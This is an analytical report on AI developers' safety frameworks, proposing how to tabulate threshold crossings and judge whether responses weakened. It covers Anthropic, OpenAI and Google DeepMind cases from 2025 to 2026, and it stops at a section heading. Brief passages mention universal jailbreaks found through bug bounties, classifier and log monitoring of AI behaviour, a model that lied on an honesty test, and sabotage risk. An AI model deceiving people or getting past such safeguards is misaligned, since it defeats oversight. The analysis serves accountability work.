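# Measuring whether AI developers respond more weakly when models cross danger thresholds

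## What developers promised to do when a model crosses a threshold

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models describes how it will determine whether a model has become dangerous and what it will do if so. The dangers are severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

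At first these promises were mostly hypothetical, because the companies judged their models too weak to trigger them. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It is now possible to check whether companies respond to such findings as firmly as they said they would, and whether their responses are getting weaker from one model to the next, but the answers depend on exactly what they promised.

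### The if-then rule

The core of most frameworks is a rule that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The condition in this rule is the capability threshold. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is a good example to follow from beginning to end.

OpenAI starts from a threat model, a description of how someone could cause severe harm with the model's help. In this one, a person with basic technical training uses the model to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and terrorist attacks with such weapons become more likely and more frequent. From this OpenAI derives a threshold it calls High, which a model reaches if it gives such a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs tests during development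 and before release to try to bring out the full extent of the model's abilities. It gives the biological tests priority and uses their results as the indicator for both kinds of weapon, because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the model is High, the company's security controls must meet a standard written for that level, and its safeguards against misuse must also meet a standard for that level before it releases the model to outsiders.

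The second threshold, Critical, is above High. A model reaches it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without a human once connected to laboratory equipment. At this level OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as at release. In April 2025 it had not yet worked out those safeguards, so its rule for Critical is to halt further development until it has.

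The weak point in this process is judging from tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold describes an event in the world (a novice succeeds in making a weapon) that no company can stage, so tests give only indirect evidence and somebody has to interpret it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" that should go off before a model reaches the dangerous level. When it goes off, the company assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of more safeguards, but it may also involve moving the alert threshold if the company concludes that the danger is still distant. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments often involve subjective analysis. Anthropic (2026) similarly wrote, in a note on its model Claude Opus 4.6, that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out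 with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. An if-then rule can therefore fail without anyone breaking it, because the company only has to act if it declares that the threshold has been crossed.

### Three vocabularies

The three leading developers use different names for their levels, and the names refer to different kinds of thing.

| Developer | Name | What it refers to | What the developer says it will do |
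|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level (ASL) | A set of safeguards, such as ASL-3 | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI | High capability | An ability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Put safeguards in place before release, and security controls during development |
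| OpenAI | Critical capability | An ability that opens a new route to severe harm, without precedent | Require safeguards during development too, and halt until it has specified them |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | The minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a given path | Apply security and deployment safeguards, and support the risk assessment with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) |
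| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | A lower level, for significant rather than severe risk | Apply the same process in proportion to the risk |

The meaning of Anthropic's term "ASL" has also changed. The changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that it at first referred to both models and safeguards. From October 2024 it referred only to safeguards, and separate Capability Thresholds determined when the company needed those safeguards. The current version, 3.4, keeps the term for protections that already exist. It no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, which Anthropic came to consider too rigid, and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is contained.

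OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "critical" for different levels of danger. Critical is OpenAI's upper threshold, while the first of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels for weapons is closer to OpenAI's High threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects wording that makes this fairly clear. Google DeepMind's level concerns help to actors with low to medium resources, and Anthropic's nearest equivalent concerns significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Comparing each company with its own past is therefore safer than matching the three companies' levels by name.

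### Origins and legal standing

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), as listed in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, is dated 17 May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which committed them to publishing their own frameworks. Four more joined afterwards. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development. A framework without thresholds can't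 be used to measure whether its developer responds more weakly when a model crosses one.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents. They have since become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European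 Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and must send their framework and each update to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to write and publish safety documents of this kind.

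These laws make revisions easier to find but not necessarily easier to understand. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change, Zhu (2026) observes that neither California nor the EU requires developers to identify each commitment they alter. California's statute also does not define "material modification." Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy regulators. According to Zhu, the changelog for the compliance framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts it, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of what changed.

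The law may also encourage weaker promises, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less or to use vaguer terms. This is inferred from the incentives, and nobody has yet shown that it explains a particular revision. But it is one reason not to treat a framework's wording as a direct measure of how careful the company is.

### Promise, practice and account

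A developer's response to danger can weaken in three places. The first is the promise, which is the text of the framework. The second is the practice, which is what the company does for a given model, such as the filters it runs, the security it maintains, and the time it allows for testing. The third is the account, which is what the company tells outsiders about its practice, mainly in the system card it publishes with a model.

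The three can change separately. In August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI described new measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had also extended automated monitoring to more training and evaluation runs, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the runs being monitored. OpenAI wrote that this approach went beyond its existing framework, which it would revise later. Someone who compared only the framework's texts from April 2025 and August 2026 would therefore have found no change, even though OpenAI's practice had changed.

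An older and smaller case at Anthropic involves all three. The company's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In practice, one round in 2024 finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Outsiders know about these shortfalls because Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and published the result, so its account was good. In the same update, Anthropic changed the promise by lengthening the interval to six months.

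This case also shows why a company's account of its practice needs to be treated separately from the practice itself. Outsiders see the practice almost entirely through what the company publishes. A developer that reports its lapses will look worse than one that reports nothing, even if the second has more of them. If a company stops reporting a particular test, it may have stopped running the test or only stopped writing about it. A safeguard that outsiders can't confirm should therefore be recorded as "unknown". Counting it as absent would treat every drop in disclosure as a drop in safety, and counting it as present would reward the company for disclosing less.

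### Weakening and adaptation

Anthropic said it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That is plausible, but a company that simply found the old rule inconvenient would say the same, so the explanation doesn't settle whether the change weakened the commitment.

From here on, "weakening" means a change that makes the promised or actual response to a comparable danger less demanding, less certain or harder to check. "Adaptation" means a change that corrects a poorly designed rule without reducing protection. Neither definition depends on motive, so a company can weaken its response in good faith and for reasons that many experts would accept.

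A practical way to tell the two apart is to compare what the old and new rules would require for a particular model. If the new rule requires less, the next step is to look for something that makes up the difference. The old testing interval would have produced twice as many rounds, so the change counts as an adaptation only if each round under the new rule is improved enough to catch a dangerous model at least as early. Anthropic's later tests could in principle show this, but the announcement of the new rule could not, so a revision like this one should stay unclassified until there is evidence from practice.

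Some changes are mixed. In October 2024 Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise concern too early. A written case that draws on all the evidence may well protect better than a fixed list of tests, but it is harder to check. An outsider can see whether a company ran a listed test, but can only form an opinion on whether an argument is good enough. By the definition above, this change is a weakening in one respect and possibly a gain in another, so it is better to record the direction of each element than to give a single verdict of "weaker" or "stronger".

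Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They rightly add that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. Readers can use the reasons to decide what to look for in the next model's safeguards, but the reasons do not prove that a change was legitimate, because the developer writes them.

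### Fixed and danger-adjusted standards

Both definitions refer to a comparable danger, but the danger has grown. If a company applies the same safeguards to each new model as models become more capable, its response has not weakened when judged by the safeguards alone, but it has steadily weakened relative to the danger.

A little arithmetic shows how. Let the expected harm from misuse be

$$H = n \times q \times d$$

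where $n$ is the number of attempts to misuse the model, $q$ is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards and $d$ is the average harm from an attempt that gets through. Say the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, so that $q$ is 1%. If the next model is twice as useful to an attacker, $d$ doubles, and with the same safeguards $H$ doubles too. To keep $H$ where it was, the company has to bring $q$ down to 0.5%. The numbers are invented, but the relation holds whatever they are. The model need not even change. Stelling and colleagues point out that new attack methods, or better software built around a model, can call for updated safeguards while the model's own capabilities stay constant. In the formula, $q$ or $d$ creeps upward after release.

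A fixed standard asks whether the company still does what it promised for a given threshold. A danger-adjusted standard asks whether the response has kept pace with the danger. Anthropic's current policy gives different results under the two. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, it plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses, along with policy work on early detection. The same table recommends more than that for the industry as a whole. Safeguards against the second danger should hold even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean security around level 4 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. Under a fixed standard, Anthropic's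 plan for the second threshold is no weaker than its plan for the first. Under a danger-adjusted standard, with Anthropic's own recommendation as the yardstick, the plan falls short. (It sets a minimum, so the company's practice may still exceed it.)

"Danger" can also mean either the total risk from a model or only the risk it adds to what is already available elsewhere. Google DeepMind's framework allows for the second reading. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little. Anthropic's policy rests on a related argument, that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This reasoning is hard to fault when judging the effect of a single release, but it has a serious defect as a way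 to measure weakening, because each company's lax safeguards become a reason for the next company to relax its own. If all of them declined together, none would register as having weakened. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective slide. Total risk is therefore the better choice for measuring weakening over time, and an appeal to competitors belongs in the record as the developer's stated reason.

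An analyst has to choose between a fixed and a danger-adjusted standard before measuring. The same facts can support "no change" or "steady decline" depending on the standard, so an analyst who chose afterwards could pick the one that gives the conclusion they want. A fixed standard requires the old text, the new text and a description of the safeguards, while a danger-adjusted standard requires an estimate of how dangerous each model is. Most of the evidence for that estimate comes from the developer's own tests, which are compared with thresholds that the developer can redefine. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May.

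For these reasons, the fixed standard is the better main measure. It misses cases where a response stays the same while the danger grows, so researchers should also report the danger-adjusted reading as a second result and state in writing, beforehand, what would count as a sufficiently stronger response. If a company weakens its promise and then keeps the weaker version, checking only the newer text would show full compliance. Researchers should therefore check each response against both the framework in force on the day of the determination and the version that applied when the company first promised to act at that threshold.

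## List the crossings and compare the promised response with the one given

Judging whether responses have become weaker requires a list of the occasions that called for a response. The most useful form is a table with one row for each model and threshold. Each row gives the developer, the model, the threshold, the developer's wording when it declared the crossing, the framework version in force that day, the promised response, the actual response and the source.

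### How to fill in a row

The entries should come from developers' own documents wherever possible. Most declarations appear in system cards or in reports published on release day, but a search limited to those would miss some. On 10 November 2026, for example, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

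The table should quote the developer's exact wording, because "reached" and "not ruled out" are different findings. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company strengthened its safeguards anyway because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so the company could not rule out that stronger safeguards were needed.

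Developers sometimes revise their frameworks shortly before a release, so the analyst should check which version was in force at the time. Anthropic changed its policy eight days before it released Opus 4 and again two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Safeguards can also change soon after a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and two days later the company rewrote its description of one set of safeguards because it had changed how they worked. The analyst should therefore date each entry for the response and keep a copy of the document as it stood on that date.

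When people disagree about what a developer promised, the table needs both readings. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as High for cybersecurity. Gallagher describes the resulting dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. Later in the report, it acknowledged that its safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to evaluate. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

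The response matched the promise on OpenAI's reading but fell short on the other reading. OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can reliably test for, so outsiders could never show that the safeguards were required.

### Crossings from 2025 to 2026

The table starts in 2025 because the leading companies changed their argument for safety that year. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, observed in 2025 that a developer can argue either that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards will hold even if the model has them. Until May, the companies relied on the first argument. About three months later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and relying on safeguards.

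The companies now had to show that their safeguards worked, and some gave better evidence than others. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans and decent evidence for their filters against misuse. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and xAI had said it used "filters" without explaining what they were. Before this change, he had also argued that the companies' test reports did not support their denials. If he was right, some models may have crossed a threshold before the first crossing listed in the table.

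OpenAI's first crossing came in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A Google DeepMind alert should get a row in the list, but it should count as a crossing only if the company also says that it cannot rule one out. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to set off an alert, in the first half of 2025. The alert concerned cyberattacks, and the company judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for CBRN weapons in August 2025.

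Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest case to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic released it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Two months later Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". This was not a threshold in the framework's sense, because the restriction mainly concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has thresholds for known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The version in force at the time was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). According to an outside summary of the model's system card, *Section 2*, Anthropic judged that its automated research threshold did not apply, because it attributed the model's unusually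 fast gains to human researchers.

The tightest release restriction in the table was therefore a response to a danger for which Anthropic had promised none in its policy. An analyst who checked only whether companies kept their promises would miss this restriction. Such a restriction is also fragile evidence, because a company can drop it without breaking any rule.

The most recent row is Anthropic's statement of 10 November about models it expects to build. Anthropic is still developing its response. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model and move staff to safety work, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

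| Developer, model, date | Threshold | Declaration | Framework in force | Response promised | Response given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first half of 2025 | Help with cyberattacks | Alert reached, threshold not reached | Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 | A response plan | Faster work on safeguards | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help for novices with CBRN weapons | Not ruled out | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | ASL-3 safeguards and security before release | Filters for biological weapons, monitoring, over 100 new security controls | Anthropic |
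| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biological and chemical | Treated as High, no definitive evidence | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Safeguards and security at the High standard | Monitoring of conversations, training to refuse, account bans | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cyber | Treated as High | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | The High standard; whether this included misalignment safeguards is disputed | Cyber safeguards; misalignment safeguards possibly below standard | Gallagher |
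| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None for cyberattacks | "Significant risks", in a later statement | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | None for this danger | Release to a limited group only | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Help for novices with known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as reached | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved | Wider filters, 30-day data retention, unfiltered version for vetted partners only | Anthropic |
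| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cyber | Might be reached | Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Halt to development until safeguards are specified | Two-week pause in one type of training, more monitoring | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, expected models, November 2026 | Automated research | Met, on expectation | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Security research, logging, alignment assessments, red-teaming, external review | Delay and staff transfers, partly under way before the declaration | Zinner; Mathur |

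Once one of a developer's models crosses a threshold, its later models usually cross it too. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help novices with known weapons, and it reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1. Each repeat crossing deserves its own row because it shows whether the response lasts. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which counts as no change under a fixed standard.

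### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5 compared

The rows for Opus 4 and Fable 5 can be compared closely, because they share a developer and nearly the same threshold. (The 2025 threshold included radiological and nuclear weapons, and the 2026 one covers only chemical and biological weapons.)

Under version 2.2, which applied to Opus 4, Anthropic promised to deploy a model past this threshold only if it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and done a further assessment of whether the model needed more. The safeguards had to make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and security had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against most attackers.

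By the time Fable 5 was released, Anthropic had restated its promise in terms of its own past practice, as a plan to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The same plan appears in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect a month after the release. This makes the comparison easier than usual, since the response to Opus 4 is the minimum for Fable 5. The policy as a whole had become less binding since Opus 4, but that change belongs in the comparison of framework versions.

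**Filters and monitoring.** The main safeguard on Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users typed and what the model wrote, and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. Slower, more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards, and a bug bounty paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards. The bounty and other attacks turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had found remedies. At first the classifiers were narrower than the threshold that had triggered them, because they covered only biological weapons and the threshold covered all four kinds. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests still applied to the other three.

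Anthropic kept classifiers of this kind for Fable 5 and added much broader ones. For now, most requests about biology and chemistry go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of requests was enough. One reason was a test of predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at this without having been trained for it. The company also began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

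The later response is therefore stronger in coverage and monitoring, but it is less clear whether the filters are harder to break. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but this result is for the cybersecurity classifiers and does not belong in a row about biological weapons. The fallback also gives users more than a refusal would. When the filters block a user's request to Fable 5, the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which has its own ASL-3 filters but is far more capable than the models of early 2025.

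**Security.** Anthropic reported adding more than 100 security controls for Opus 4, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights and a rule that a second person must approve any access to them. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5–10% that the standard anticipated. Its launch announcement for Fable 5 gives no comparable detail on how it protects the weights. Under the newer policy, Anthropic reports such updates in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. The security entry at release is therefore "unknown", and the verdict is "not comparable" until an analyst can fill in the entry from a Risk Report covering Fable 5.

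Anthropic had just made the standard for Opus 4 easier to meet. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Stein-Perlman presumed that the company could not meet the older standard, while Anthropic called the revision minor. The public record does not settle who was right, but the Opus 4 response may well have fallen short of the standard as written in early May 2025.

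**Access.** Anthropic made Opus 4 generally available and exempted some vetted users from particular filters. With the 2026 model it split the release. Fable 5 went to everyone, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners at first, with a programme for selected biology researchers to follow. This is a tighter arrangement for a more dangerous model. (The US Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions for part of June. That was the government's decision and should not count as part of Anthropic's response.)

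Under the fixed standard, the response to Fable 5 was stronger in filters, monitoring and access, but its relative strength in security is unknown. The response looks less reassuring when adjusted for danger. The ASL-3 security standard left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and anyone who steals the weights escapes the filters. Well-resourced attackers are not necessarily states, but the argument for leaving the strongest attackers out of scope is now weaker.

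The Opus 4 response also needs checking against the original promise. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Opus 4 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Obsolete, this still left out the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the original commitment included. The Opus 4 response therefore largely meets the policy in force at its release but falls short of the 2023 policy on this point.

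### Anthropic's statement of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In that case, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

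Doubling the rate is a more demanding condition than it may sound. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, so that effective scale grows by a factor of 9. Twice the rate means two such years of progress in one:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

Doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other inputs.

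In its 10 November filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so outsiders have little means of checking the determination.

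There is good reason to allow a declaration based on expectation, because evidence of acceleration arrives late. The research behind a faster trend is finished before the trend shows up in test results. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its prospectus an admission that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until after it occurred. Declaring early is therefore more cautious than waiting for proof, provided the response also comes early.

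The evidence on that is mixed. For this threshold, Anthropic's policy promises several things that the company can finish before or after the declaration:

- **Security research.** Anthropic promised to complete ambitious projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. It reported in April 2026 that it had launched them.
- **Finding jailbreaks.** It promised internal testing of its safeguards that outperforms its bug-bounty participants. It marked a goal of this kind complete on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The comparison used its biological weapons classifiers, whereas the promise in the policy covers deployment safeguards in general.
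- **Logging.** It promised to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for threats, including concerning behaviour by employees and by AI systems. Whether it has achieved this is unknown.
- **External review.** It promised Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent party.

The last promise has a gap. At a minimum, the policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the automated research threshold. In November the company declared the threshold met without naming any model that crosses it, so the declaration might not trigger this requirement if the policy is read literally. The separate promise of externally reviewed Risk Reports should still apply.

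Anthropic did more than its policy required in other respects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented voluntary steps as a start on the legislation he was proposing. Mathur reports that the company moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

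One of these measures, the delay, came before the November determination. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met. Only the company knows the original start date, and outsiders will not see training begin. The delay may well have been a response to the same acceleration, but the determination cannot have caused it unless Anthropic had made the determination privately and announced it afterwards. The safest entry gives the date of each measure and marks it as "before" or "after" the declaration.

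Anthropic's models had not crossed this threshold before, so we can't compare its response with an earlier one, but we can compare it with an earlier promise. In 2025, Anthropic promised that dramatic acceleration would trigger a security standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing its models. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends security of roughly that kind to the whole industry, and its own plan is to complete research projects on it. The known response is therefore weaker on security than the 2025 promise.

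### What the list distorts or leaves out

The table includes Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent as precautionary cases, meaning that their developers acted before they were sure the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove Opus 4's protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Removing them would look like weakening, even though the company would only be correcting a false alarm. A cautious developer will also have more rows in the table than a careless one with identical models. Analysts should therefore compare precautionary cases with one another and avoid ranking companies by their number of crossings.

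Companies may not declare every crossing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has said that the older version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He does not believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, a company has less reason to avoid declaring a crossing when its safeguards are ready, as they were for Opus 4, than when it would have to stop and build them. The list will therefore tend to contain the crossings that companies were prepared for, which will make their record look better than it is.

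A second list, of suspected crossings, helps to correct for this. Each entry needs the evidence, the name of whoever suspects the crossing and the developer's answer. Fable 5 belongs on the list for the threshold on new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a model needed the higher protections unless the company had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. Such an unclear judgement seems unlikely to have passed that test. In practice, the judgement made less difference to the model's protections than it might seem, because Fable 5's broad biology filters resemble what Anthropic plans under its policy for models that do cross the threshold.

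Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In an independent assessment of the public evidence, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic based this conclusion mostly on the model's failures in exercises run by people, where it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such findings depend heavily on who runs the exercise and how hard they push the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' early November study of Anthropic as showing that the company had already crossed the automated research threshold. Within days, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

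Other suspected cases depend on whether a rule applied. In its framework of August 2025, xAI barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. This is close to an open breach, since the number was public and xAI claimed the exemption afterwards. In February 2026 Google released an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations for any material increase in performance, but told Gallagher's group that the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had run further safety evaluations, but did not publish them. Nobody outside Google can tell whether this model crossed a threshold, so the entry is "not assessed in public".

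A developer can also respond without declaring a crossing. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model because it had doubts about that conclusion. Cases like this count in the company's favour, and a table restricted to declared crossings would omit them.

**Thresholds revised before a release.** Just before Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The current wording requires that a model can functionally substitute for rare experts, whereas the threshold for known weapons requires that it can "significantly help". Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model would probably have crossed a threshold set at significant help, but it did not cross the one set at substitution.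 The revised wording may still describe the real danger better, as Anthropic argued. For each release that follows a revision, the analyst should apply the old and new wording to the same test results and record whether the model crosses the threshold under each.

The table leaves out developers that have not published a framework, because they have made no promise to compare with their response. METR's count of published frameworks included none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers. An average of the rows would therefore cover only companies with frameworks, and it would improve if the company with the worst record withdrew its framework. For this reason, the table should come with a list of comparably capable models from developers without frameworks, each marked "no promise". If a listed model matches one that triggered safeguards at another company, the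 analyst can still record which safeguards the listed model's developer applied.

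## Compare successive versions of the frameworks

A developer can loosen a promise and then keep the looser version, so an analyst also has to compare each version of a framework with the previous one, promise by promise. Zhu developed a procedure for this and applied it to the seven developers with at least two published versions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

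### Trace each commitment to its successor

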